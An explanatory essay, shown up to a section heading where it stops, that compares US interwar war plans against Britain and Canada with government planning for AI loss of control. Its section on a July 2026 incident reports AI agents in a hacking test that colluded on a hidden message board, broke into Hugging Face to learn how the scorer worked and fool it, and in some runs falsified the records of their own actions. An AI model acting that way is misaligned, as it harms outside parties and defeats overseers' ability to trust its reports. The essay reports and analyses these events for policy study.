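# Why Militaries Plan for Implausible Wars, and What That Means for AI Loss-of-Control Planning

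## What colour plans, war games and AI loss of control are

A contingency plan is a written plan for an event that may never happen. Fire brigades, hospitals and central banks routinely keep such plans. Armed forces do too, and have often written them for wars they did not expect to fight. Between the two world wars, the United States had a plan for war with Japan, which its officers thought quite likely, and another, War Plan Red, for war with the British Empire, which hardly anyone thought likely. Officers worked on these "colour plans" for years, and students at two military colleges practised on them.

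Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and officials worry about a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists or evades their attempts to correct it. Others think this is science fiction. A government that tends to agree with the sceptics still has to decide whether to keep a plan for a rogue AI, with somebody in charge of it and money to revise it. The colour plans can help with that decision because many of the officers who wrote them were just as doubtful about the wars they were planning.

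### What a plan contains

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines a contingency plan as a plan for "possible operations" that rests on "identified and assumed planning factors". The assumptions matter most because the rest of the plan follows from them. In a real emergency planners can start from facts, but for an imagined one they have to assume who the opponent is, what it wants and who will help. The plan then sets out an aim, the forces or other means for reaching it, a sequence of steps, and a rule about who may put the plan into action.

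War Plan Orange, the plan for war with Japan, had all of these parts. The historian Louis Morton describes the version that the Army and Navy completed in 1924 in *Germany First*. The planners assumed that the two countries would fight without allies and only in the Pacific. They aimed to defeat Japan by "isolation and harassment", if possible without invading it. The fleet was the main force, and the Army's task was to hold Manila Bay in the Philippines, the only harbour west of Pearl Harbor big enough for the fleet. The garrison would hold out while the fleet crossed the ocean, and the Navy would then cut Japan's sea routes. The secretaries of war and of the navy both signed the plan, but this did not put it into effect. In NATO's usage, a plan becomes an order only at a set time or on a signal.

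Plans also vary enormously in detail, so a government that claims to "have a plan" may have only a few pages. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* sets out four levels of detail for today's American commanders. The lowest is an estimate that compares several courses of action and may be no longer than a memorandum. The highest is a complete operations plan with every annex, the specific forces and a timetable for moving them.

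A standing plan is a contingency plan with an owner who keeps it on file and revises it. By Morton's count, planners revised War Plan Orange at least half a dozen times between 1924 and 1938.

Playbooks, war games and tabletop exercises are easily confused with plans. A playbook is narrower than a plan and lists the steps that responders take, in order, once a certain kind of incident has begun. Cybersecurity playbooks, for example, run from detecting an intrusion, through stopping its spread and removing its cause, to restoring service. In a war game, people on opposing sides make decisions in a simulated conflict and then have to deal with the results, which umpires or rules determine. In a tabletop exercise, key staff discuss a simulated scenario "in an informal setting", according to CalHospitalPrepare, a preparedness programme for Californian hospitals. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*,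 from the US federal emergency agency, groups games and tabletop exercises together because both can teach people an existing plan or help them write a new one. For loss-of-control planning, the important difference is that a war game has an opponent. Officials in a tabletop exercise can simply agree that their shutdown order worked, but an opposing player in a war game has a strong reason to find a way round it.

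### The Joint Board, the colours and the colleges

The two service secretaries created the Joint Board in 1903 to make the Army and the Navy work together. It had eight members, four officers from each service, and no command authority, according to *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the Army's official history. Its recommendations took effect only when both secretaries, and in some cases the president, approved them. In April 1904, shortly after Japan attacked Russia, the Army's chief of staff, Lieutenant General Adna Chaffee, proposed a series of joint plans for emergencies, and war plans then became the board's main business. A reorganisation in 1919 cut the board to six members and gave it a Joint Planning Committee of eight officers, who did the detailed work. The Army and the Navy each wrote their own plan to fit the joint one, and commanders in the field and at sea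 wrote further plans to carry those out.

From 1904 to 1939, US planners gave each opponent or situation a colour. The United States was Blue. StrategyPage's *Uncle Sam's Technicolor War Plans* lists about thirty colours, with shades of red for the parts of the British Empire. The table gives the main ones, and its core entries match the shorter list that Routledge prints for Steven Ross's history *American War Plans, 1890–1939*.

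| Colour | Opponent or situation |
|---|---|
| Orange | Japan |
| Red | Great Britain |
| Crimson | Canada |
| Red-Orange | Great Britain and Japan together |
| Black | Germany |
| Green | Mexico |
| Yellow | China |
| Gold | France |
| Tan | Cuba |
| White | Disorder inside the United States |

Lists of the colour codes differ on some countries. StrategyPage gives Purple as Brazil and later Russia, while Struve (2025), in *The Army in the Interwar*, gives it as large parts of South America. Some of the early plans were little more than abstract exercises, and the Joint Board never approved a joint plan for Red-Orange. In late 1938 and early 1939 the board ordered a new set, the five Rainbow plans, for wars against several powers at once. By the spring of 1941, according to the historian Mark Stoler (2016), President Franklin Roosevelt and the armed forces had settled on Rainbow 5, which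 put the defeat of Germany first.

The Army War College, then in Washington, prepared experienced officers for senior posts. It also served as a planning organisation for the War Department, according to an Alexander Hamilton Society note on Henry Gole's book *The Road to Rainbow*. Lieutenant Colonel Mike Loftus writes in the college's online journal War Room (2025) that students working on Orange reviewed the existing plans, wrote rival versions and gamed them, free of the constraints that bound the official planners. Some of their comments went back to the Joint Board or the two departments, but the main purpose was to educate the students, who might later join the staffs responsible for the real plans.

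The Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, which Rear Admiral Stephen B. Luce founded in 1884, is the older of the two. Its students worked on Orange in much the same way. Officers also moved between the colleges. Walter Krueger studied and taught at both, and headed the Army's War Plans Division for two years. In 1945 he commanded the landing at Lingayen Gulf in the Philippines, which the Orange planners had argued over for decades.

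### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control by two conditions: nobody controls what a general-purpose AI system, or a group of them, is doing, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems are those that can do many kinds of task.

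The second part rules out most everyday problems with AI. Suppose a shopkeeper lets an AI assistant handle the shop's email and bank account, and the assistant starts paying the wrong suppliers. The shopkeeper changes the passwords, the assistant stops, and the problem is over in an afternoon. Now suppose the assistant has copied itself to rented computers in a dozen countries, under untraceable names, and the only way to stop it is to switch off data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. That would be loss of control of the "extremely costly" sort. If the copies would survive even the shutdown, regaining control would be impossible.

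The panel says that for such an outcome, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, have a propensity to use them that way, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 the panel judged that existing systems were not capable enough. That was before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

Other definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and it includes cases in which people passively hand control over. The panel's report mostly leaves those cases aside and concentrates on systems that actively undermine control. The safety laboratory Apollo Research compared the definitions in use and found that some implicitly include failures that already happen, while others cover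 only far more advanced systems. It proposes grading cases instead, as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. The panel's narrow definition has an advantage for emergency planning, because a plan based on it need not cover every misbehaving chatbot.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates the two cases in the definition. When regaining control is extremely costly, people can still plan a response. When it is impossible, no response will work, so all the useful effort has to come earlier, in making computers, power grids and institutions harder to take over. The paper also distinguishes accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. A rogue AI is the adversarial kind, which more closely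 resembles an enemy in a war plan.

### Three meanings of "implausible"

People who call an event implausible may mean that it is possible but unlikely, that it is technically impossible, or that it is politically unthinkable, so that raising it seems foolish or offensive however likely it is.

War with Britain was improbable but never implausible in the technical sense. Morton observes that after 1918 Britain was the only European power able to fight the United States "with any prospect of success". But there was "no sentiment for war on either side of the Atlantic", and the planners acknowledged in their drafts that war was improbable. An Army paper of 1923 on a war against Britain and Japan together began by calling such a coalition "unlikely", and in 1935 the director of naval intelligence thought it "highly improbable" within the next decade.

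Many historians have treated a war between the United States and the British Empire as unthinkable. Gleason (2012), in *From Associates to Antagonists*, a thesis on the origins of War Plan Red, objects that they read the friendship of the 1940s back into 1919, when influential Americans saw the British Empire as a fierce commercial and naval rival. This is a good objection when applied to the plan's origins, but it does less to explain why the plan stayed on file until 1939.

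The debate over rogue AI is largely about capability. Some of the experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* who find catastrophe implausible hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, adds the argument that good AI systems could counter rogue ones, so any disaster would be recoverable. Opponents reply that a system able to modify itself can escape any guarantee. Of the three arguments against catastrophe, only the one about abilities implies that a rogue AI cannot exist. The other two imply that it would be stopped before it did irrecoverable harm. But if people can always stop such a system easily, loss of control in the panel's sense does not occur, so all three belong under "technically impossible".

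Many who take the risk seriously instead call it "improbable", but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so great. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" and treats this as a reason to keep watching. The risk is also somewhat unthinkable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that people in AI policy often see the subject as "closer to science fiction", and an official who privately puts the odds at one in a hundred may still not want to be the plan's author.

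These meanings lead to different decisions. If an event is improbable, a government can weigh its likelihood and harm against the cost of a plan. If it is impossible, a plan can be worth having only for its by-products, such as training, however terrible the harm would be. If it is unthinkable, its likelihood and harm may justify a plan that no minister will sign. In practice, few governments can be certain that something is impossible. An official who is 90% sure that no AI system could escape control still leaves a 10% chance that one could, which for planning purposes makes the event improbable rather than impossible.

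### The question and four claims about it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, managing the risk of AI loss of control could take "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty. Preparation can take many forms besides a plan on file. Four claims about the colour plans bear on whether a government should keep a standing plan for a rogue AI scenario that it judges unrealistic.

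One argument for the colour plans is that they trained people. Morton concedes that the Red-Orange plan was "admittedly unrealistic" but thinks it had great value as an exercise, because it made officers work through a war in two oceans. A related argument is that parts of the plans were later used in emergencies the planners had not foreseen. Critics can argue that such plans took more effort than they seemed to, since every revision takes skilled people away from work on likelier dangers. They can also argue that the plans alarmed foreign governments that discovered them, because a government may mistake a plan for an intention.

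Each claim could be true of war plans but not of AI planning. A planner in 1930 knew roughly how many battleships Britain had and where they would have to refuel. Nobody has comparable figures for a rogue AI, which may not exist yet and might be able to read the plan.

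## How the US Army and Navy planned a war with Britain

American officers began planning for a war with Britain within months of defeating Germany alongside it. Gleason traces the idea to the US Navy's Planning Section in London, a small wartime staff. In a memorandum of about January 1919, its members listed reasons such a war was unlikely: goodwill, trade, British investments in America, and Canada, which they counted as a hostage for British good behaviour. But they also wrote that "War may come" and examined its possible causes. By September a Navy commander, H. H. Frost, was lecturing Army students on "The Red Plan", which was still only an outline.

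The plan took eleven years to finish. According to the historian John Major in *War Plan Red* (1998), the Army told its attaché in London in August 1920 to find out whether the British were planning the same war. The answer was that Britain resented having to repay its war debts in full and was gathering Mexico, Japan and South America against the United States. In December 1925 the head of the Army's War Plans Division told his officers that Red was now their important work, and reminded them that Napoleon had taken about two hours to dictate the plan for capturing Ulm and Vienna. These officers and their Navy colleagues drafted most of the plan between 1927 and 1930.

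### The attack they expected

The planners began with an "estimate of the situation", a survey of what the enemy would want and what forces it could send. They thought the most likely cause of war was American commercial success. American firms were pushing into markets that Britain had long dominated, which would eventually endanger British living standards and "threaten economic ruin". Britain would then fight to remove its rival from world trade by destroying American merchant shipping and seizing American possessions overseas, including the Panama Canal. Major calls this diagnosis "remarkably Leninist". It is an odd one for American officers because it traces the war to their own country's prosperity.

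The American planners expected the British to attack through Canada. An army from the Montreal and Quebec region would strike south at factories in the northern states while aircraft bombed Washington, New York and Pittsburgh. Other attacks would aim to close the Great Lakes waterways, which carried nearly 90% of the country's iron ore to the smelters. The planners also worried about landings from the sea. They rated the beaches at Rehoboth and Ocean City as "excellent" for the purpose, according to History News Network's *Behind Its Warm Front, the United States Made Cold Calculations*, an extract from a 2005 Washington Post article. They thought Australia would probably lead an expedition against the Philippines.

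The planners thought Britain was extremely strong. They estimated that forty days into the war, the Royal Navy could have 14 battleships, four battle cruisers, five aircraft carriers and 130 destroyers at Halifax, the ice-free port in Nova Scotia. After sixty days, 148,000 British troops could be in Canada, and divisions would also come from India, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the Irish Free State. Totals differ between versions of the plan. Major, using the Navy's version of February 1931, counts about 2.5 million men in Canada, while Gleason, using the Joint Board's estimate of May 1930, gives 1.29 million British and Canadian troops over the first year.

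Most of the doubtful assumptions favoured Britain. The planners assumed that British diplomats would keep Europe quiet while the fleet concentrated in the Atlantic, and that British industry could supply almost everything the war needed, although Britain depended on the United States for cotton, copper and oil. American officers had earlier wondered whether the Irish might help an American force land on their coast, but the final plan dropped this idea and, most strangely, counted an Irish division on the British side. The planners also respected their enemy. Another History News Network article quotes their description of the British as "more or less phlegmatic" but noted for an "ability to fight to a finish".

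### The invasion of Canada

The American planners responded by planning to take Canada before Britain could use it. Their ultimate aim was to expel Britain from North and South America and bring about its "definite elimination" as a strong competitor in foreign trade. They had attributed almost word for word the same aim to the British. In *A 1935 US Plan for Invasion of Canada* (1995), Floyd Rudmin, a Canadian academic who put one of the related documents online, quotes the Army's mission as "ultimately, to gain complete control of Crimson" (Canada).

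In the original scheme, 25,000 soldiers would sail to Halifax and capture it, so that British reinforcements had nowhere convenient to land. At the same time, a full field army would assemble east of Lake Champlain and march on Montreal and Quebec. Further west, the Army would seize three bridgeheads across the border to protect Buffalo and the Niagara power stations, Detroit, and the canal at Sault Ste Marie. The planners also believed that taking Niagara's power and cutting off coal would cause "an immediate strangulation" of manufacturing and munitions production, as quoted in Shockley (2019), *U.S. and Canada Prepare for War Against … Each Other?*, an archivist's account of the original file.

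Another force would take Winnipeg and cut the Canadian Pacific Railway. Winnipeg lay about sixty miles from the border, and both of Canada's transcontinental railways ran through it, according to a study, reproduced by Rudmin, that two officers at the Army War College wrote in December 1935. The officers warned that large operations in Canada would be extremely difficult, "if not impossible", between November and mid-April. If the early attacks went well, the Army would then occupy the Ontario Peninsula, which had a third of Canada's munitions capacity, as well as the nickel mines at Sudbury and the area around Vancouver.

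The Navy would play a supporting role in Canada and a larger role elsewhere. It would guard the Panama Canal, cut off Britain's oil from Latin America, and intercept shipments of wheat, nickel and meat crossing the Atlantic. Marines would later seize Jamaica, Bermuda, the Bahamas and Trinidad.

The plan depended on Canada being an enemy, and the planners worried that it might stay neutral, which would have shielded Britain from America's main advantage. Shockley quotes them as calling it "advantageous" for Canada to stay with Britain, because the United States could then use its "greatly superior man-power" to overrun Canada.

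The planners also expected considerable losses. The Navy admitted that it could not stop the British from cutting five of America's ten main trade routes, and that two more would be contested. If the Philippines fell, the ships based there would have to retreat to Pearl Harbor or scatter into the Indian Ocean. According to Legion Magazine's *Invasion plans*, the planners thought the United States would have to give Alaska to Canada if Britain won outright.

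Halifax was the plan's weakest point. The Navy said it could not properly support the invasion without the port as a base, but in February 1929 the Army's director of military intelligence advised against attacking it because the Royal Navy would already be there. The War Plans Division also had doubts and preferred to concentrate on Montreal and Quebec. Under the final text, the expedition would go ahead only if conditions at the outbreak of war made it practicable and the president chose to launch it. Major regards this as effectively a cancellation. The planners had kept an operation that they did not expect to carry out, even though half their scheme depended on it.

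### Approval, revision and abandonment

The secretaries of war and the navy approved War Plan Red in May 1930, and the services issued it in February 1931. Rudmin reports that a 1934 amendment authorised US forces to use poison gas first, and to bomb Halifax if troops could not capture it. A minor revision followed in May 1935. That month, newspapers reported secret testimony about air bases near the Canadian border. In August, 36,000 soldiers in northern New York practised a motorised invasion of Canada, in the largest peacetime manoeuvres the United States had held.

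The Army then lost interest quickly. In May 1936 its staff put the plan "in low priority", and in October its chief of staff declared the plan obsolete and ordered that nobody revise or replace it. Yet the Joint Board still had it on file about two and a half years later, in May 1939, when Admiral William Leahy, the chief of naval operations, told the board it was "wholly inapplicable to present conditions". That same month, a senior naval planner called it "largely useless work".

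### Why officers planned it

The officers said they planned for what Britain could do, whatever it intended. In a February 1928 paper, which Major quotes, the Army conceded that war "seems highly improbable in the near future" but pointed out that only Britain had the sea power to attack both the American mainland and American territories overseas. It added that Canada bordered the industrial north-east, and concluded that an estimate of possible British attacks should govern peacetime preparations. There is some sense in this, because a government can change its intentions faster than it can build a battleship. But the planners did not stick to the rule. From 1919 onwards they worked from a theory about why Britain would fight, and even their estimate of British strength depended on guesses about intentions, such as whether Irishmen would cross an ocean to fight for Britain.

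Historians disagree about how serious the rivalry was. Steven Ross, whose history of the plans is a standard source, thinks that Red lacked "serious political rationale", and Henry Gole largely agrees. But in "Thinking the Unthinkable" (1997), which Gleason quotes with approval, Christopher Bell argues that naval competition, war debts and quarrels over the rights of neutral ships put "considerable strain" on relations in the 1920s. A blog post, *anglo american war of 1928* (2012), appears to reprint the opening of Bell's article and takes the argument further. According to the post, service planners assumed that states use force when their interests require it. Politicians sometimes thought so too. Winston Churchill wrote in 1927 that it was right, for the sake of peace, to keep calling war with America "unthinkable", but that "everyone knows that this is not true".

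The papers from 1919 support Bell. That September the Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, told the secretary of the navy that Britain had gone to war with every serious maritime rival and would not hesitate to do so again. Navy officers had an interest in saying this because they were asking for ships, and a large British fleet was the best argument for a large American one. But naval officers led the planning against Britain in 1919, so Major's claim that the Navy had "all along" seen Japan as the real threat and Red as a diversion cannot be right for that year.

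The rivalry does less to explain the plan's later life. Relations were at their worst from 1927 to 1929, during a dispute over cruisers, and then improved sharply. Gleason himself notes that the two countries settled their naval differences at the London Conference of 1930, the same year the secretaries approved the plan.

By then the Army had another use for Red. The War Department's General Mobilization Plan of 1928 foresaw an army of 4.6 million men, and hardly any other imaginable enemy would have required so many. Major concludes that Red had become little more than a theoretical way to test that figure. Loftus, the Army officer writing in War Room, similarly says that the colour plans in general were less useful for deciding what to do with forces than for working out what might lead to a war and how large a force it would take. The dates fit this explanation well. In 1936 the chief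 of staff cut the mobilisation targets, which the work on Red had helped to show were far too ambitious, and he dropped Red the same year. The explanation would also account for the flattering estimate of British strength, since a test of mobilisation needs a formidable opponent.

Habit alone does not explain Red, because planning for war with Britain had lapsed by 1919. American naval officers had drawn up plans for such a war as early as 1890, as Crawford (2016) recounts in *US Naval Plans for War with the United Kingdom in the 1890s*, and students at the Naval War College elaborated them in 1894 and 1895. One of the class of 1894, Lieutenant J. J. Hunker, wrote a plan to attack Halifax, which the Navy's history office has published as *The United States Plans Invasion of Nova Scotia, Canada*. The historian Thaddeus Holt offered a cynical version of the habit explanation, writing that Red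 existed "to give colonels and captains something to do". But President Woodrow Wilson disliked war planning, the Joint Board had fallen into disuse after a crisis with Japan in 1913, and in 1919 neither department had an official war plan of any kind, so somebody had to decide to start planning again and to include Britain.

Bell and Gleason therefore seem right about why the work began, while Ross and Gole seem closer to the truth about why it continued. Real suspicion prompted the plan, but without anyone having to announce the change, the plan had become an exercise within about ten years.

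### The same war from London and Ottawa

The British also thought about the war, but never wrote a formal plan for it. Vice-Admiral Sir Osmond Brock, the deputy chief of the naval staff, called it "very improbable" but not "impossible", according to Jonny Wilkes in a magazine article also called *War Plan Red*. The British worried that a blockade could lead to war. If Britain were fighting another country and American merchants kept trading with the enemy, the Royal Navy would try to stop their ships, which American warships might be escorting. This was at least as plausible as the American theory about markets, because the two countries had quarrelled over such a blockade between 1914 and 1916.

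The Royal Navy meant to send a battle fleet across the Atlantic if war came, but Wilkes thinks Britain would probably have let Canada fall and fought elsewhere. In that case, it is unclear what the fleet would have done on arrival. The British had no written plan, so they did not have to decide.

The Canadians had to be more specific. Lieutenant-Colonel James "Buster" Sutherland Brown, the Canadian Army's director of military operations and intelligence, drafted Defence Scheme No. 1 in late 1920 and early 1921, according to Godefroy (2005), who reviewed a biography by Brown's son. The web page *From the Stacks* reproduces extracts from the scheme, which is dated 12 April 1921. Most Canadians, and most of their railways and factories, lay close to the American border, so Brown argued that an army on the defensive would have no room to fall back. "Depth can only be gained by Offensive Action",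 he wrote. He admitted that with one Canadian to every twelve Americans this looked "almost hopeless".

His solution was to attack as soon as war was declared. Fast-moving "flying columns" would cross the border immediately, and the main divisions would set out within three or four days, before they had reached full strength. Troops from the Pacific coast would occupy Seattle, Spokane and Portland. Those from the prairies would head for Fargo and then Minneapolis and St Paul. The Quebec force would converge on Albany, and the one from the Maritime provinces would enter Maine. The Great Lakes region was the only one where the Canadians would stay mainly on the defensive, with raids across the rivers. The Canadians could not hope to keep any of the territory they took, so they would destroy bridges and railways as they withdrew, to gain time until help arrived from Britain.

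Brown and the American planners guessed each other's moves fairly well, as both could have done from a good map. Brown expected the Americans to attack Montreal and Ottawa, the Ontario Peninsula, Quebec, Winnipeg and the area around Vancouver. The list they later drew up was similar but included Halifax. The Americans feared a British advance towards Albany.

In the spring of 1921, according to Legion Magazine, Brown and four other officers drove through northern New York in civilian clothes to scout the ground. They photographed bridges and canals, bought maps at petrol stations and chatted to the inhabitants. His report had 60 pages and 56 photographs. On a second tour, through Vermont in 1922, he described one man as "fat and lazy but pleasant and congenial" and decided that Vermonters would make good soldiers if they had a cause. In 1926 he sent another officer round northern Michigan.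 Since the main text of the plan dates from April 1921, these later trips can only have added detail to a plan whose outline was already fixed.

The popular historian Pierre Berton dismissed the scheme as "madcap", while Major-General George Pearkes, a much-decorated Canadian soldier, thought that it "just might have worked". The scheme's great weakness was that success depended on British reinforcements, which Brown had no power to promise. He also hoped that Japan, then Britain's ally, would attack, but the alliance ended that same year.

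General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian chief of staff, got rid of the scheme. Legion Magazine says that the army had shelved it by 1929 and that McNaughton had most of the papers burned in 1933 because relations with the United States had become so stable. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Brown, James Sutherland* dates the decision to 1931 and gives a different reason, that the Americans would inevitably have won. In Washington, the Joint Board left Red on file.

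### Forces, money and political direction

The Americans had the population and industry to win such a war eventually, but very little to start it with. In the summer of 1930 the Regular Army had 102,700 officers and men in the continental United States. The National Guard and the Organized Reserve brought the total to fewer than 400,000, less than a tenth of what the mobilisation plan required. The planners admitted that they would not have enough troops for the opening operations, or enough equipment for the troops they had. They described the Air Corps as "only a very weak force", and it could not have stopped the raids they predicted on Boston and New York.

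The US fleet was based on the Pacific coast to deter Japan, so it would have to pass through the Panama Canal before it could fight in the Atlantic. The voyage would take eight days if the fleet was already near the canal. But the planners accepted that moving it hurriedly would probably start the war, and that British aircraft might then wreck the locks and leave the ships stranded.

More money would have fixed some of these defects, but the government had none to spare during the Depression. An army of 4.6 million was far more than it could support when it was equipping less than a tenth of that number. Approving the plan did not oblige anyone to fund it.

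Political direction was even scarcer. Brown told his commanders that statesmen choose the time and place of a war and leave the soldier "to make the best of them". According to his son's biography of him, which *From the Stacks* quotes, Brown's own scheme was "not fully disclosed to the Government". In Washington two cabinet secretaries did sign the plan, but its account of why Britain would fight had come from naval staffs in 1919 and had changed little since. Such planning could differ greatly from what politicians expected. *anglo american war of 1928* describes a lunch in July 1927 at which the British ambassador, Sir Esme Howard, and Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, discussed how to persuade the public that an Anglo-American war was absurd, and then how each side would fight one. Hoover predicted that Canada would declare itself neutral and that the United States would only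 attack British trade. Both men assumed that neither battle fleet would risk crossing the Atlantic. Three years later, when Hoover was president, two members of his cabinet approved a plan that had the British fleet at Halifax and an American army marching on Montreal.

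## How likely governments think a loss of control is, and what plans they hold

The American officers who planned a war with Britain recorded how likely they thought it was. Governments have been vaguer about the likelihood of losing control of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI systems had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible source of risk. But the declaration doesn't estimate how likely such harm is, and "potential" could mean anything from a one-in-a-million chance to an even one.

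### How officials and experts rate the risk

Researchers have been more willing to give numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control" advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The survey is poor evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence that many researchers take it seriously. These questions also had no time limit, so planners can't use the answers to estimate when such a disaster might happen.

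In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and hundreds of scientists signed a statement that ranked the danger of AI wiping out humanity alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article by a former Trump transition official and a Chinese dissident, cites the statement and adds that "nobody knows how close we are" to a catastrophe that people could not contain. Wasinger and Yang treat this ignorance as a reason to prepare. It is a fairly weak reason on its own, because it would also justify preparing for many other disasters that nobody can date.

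President Donald Trump's view is less clear. On 14 September 2026, he dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). About two weeks later, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and on 4 October he announced a task force on the subject. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

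These remarks don't necessarily conflict. A president can think extinction is a fantasy and still want to know when one company's software breaks into another's. As a result, the government has a task force on a risk its leader doubts, much as the Joint Board kept a plan for a war it did not expect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test. An agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions on its own, such as running programs. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible.

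The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that agents given impossible tasks had begun looking for ways to cheat, and that on the evening of 8 July one of them had set up a message board that others could find. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

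The agents began attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, on 11 July. About 700 of them took part, and by that afternoon roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. It wound down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. The investigators do not know why so many ended at once.

Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags without earning them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on that check.

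The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One acted as a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others passed its work further down. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own results to get information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

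METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. AI agents, which the investigators describe as "often-unreliable", did much of the reading of around 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The terms of the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The headline counts are probably about right, since they come largely from a copy of the message board itself. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends on interpreting the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

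The victim and the developer were the first to respond in public. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections around its tests (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Two days later, two congressmen introduced a bill. Other members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that the attack was foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

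All of this came after the attack, which had been over for about nine days when OpenAI told the public whose agents they were. Even a government with an excellent response plan could not have used the plan unless someone had told it about the attack sooner.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Sceptics can reasonably argue that nothing went rogue in July. OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". It had told systems that were good at hacking to hack, given some of them tasks that nobody could complete, and promised them a score at the end. The agents then behaved as a badly designed test encourages. METR's findings support this reading, since the agents were trying to pass and, as far as the investigators could tell, were not trying to escape or survive. If the sceptics are right, OpenAI needed a better test and better security, and governments don't need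 an emergency plan for such incidents.

The main difficulty for this view is that the agents recognised the attack was outside their tasks and joined in anyway. Their secrecy is weaker evidence against the view than it might seem, because a student who cheats also has to hide it from the examiner. Their willingness to take risks for one another is harder to explain as ordinary cheating. But some of the agents who volunteered believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

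The dispute matters mainly for predicting the next incident, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whichever side is right. A system pursuing a badly written task should stop when the task ends or somebody corrects it, whereas one trying to preserve itself would treat the correction as an obstacle. Only the second would behave like the enemy in a war plan. The July agents were "rogue" in a loose sense, because they acted against OpenAI's wishes and tried to fool the system meant to judge them. But the attack did not meet the international panel's definition of loss of control, since ending it was neither impossible nor, it seems, very expensive.

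The incident showed that AI systems can get out of a test and into another company's computers, and that hundreds of them can organise themselves to do it. Hiscott and colleagues add that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. Sceptics who believe people will always stop such systems in time can point out that the July attack lasted only about two days. That example may not support them, though, because nobody outside OpenAI has explained what stopped the attack.

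### What exists on paper

Politicians tend to use the word "plan" for several kinds of government document. A law may require a company to take precautions. A reporting duty requires someone to tell the government about an incident, and a power to act lets an official order a company to respond. A response plan sets out who does what, and in what order, once an incident starts. The table sorts the main measures into these categories.

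| Where | Measure | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on AI models | Power to act | Used in June 2026, then lifted |
| United States | Super Intelligence Force | Task force | Due to finish in February 2027 |
| United States | Accord with six AI companies | Voluntary pledge | First deadlines on 31 December |
| United States | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law, with a reporting duty and a power to act | In a House committee |
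| United States | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | Proposed laws, with powers to block models | None passed |
| California | SB 53 | Law with a reporting duty | In force |
| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | General emergency power | In force |
| China | National emergency plan | General response plan that mentions AI | In force |
| China | Guidance from the standards committee TC260 | Response procedure for companies | Published |
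| European Union | AI Act | Law with a power to act | In force, in stages |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code with reporting deadlines | In use |

### The United States: a power already used

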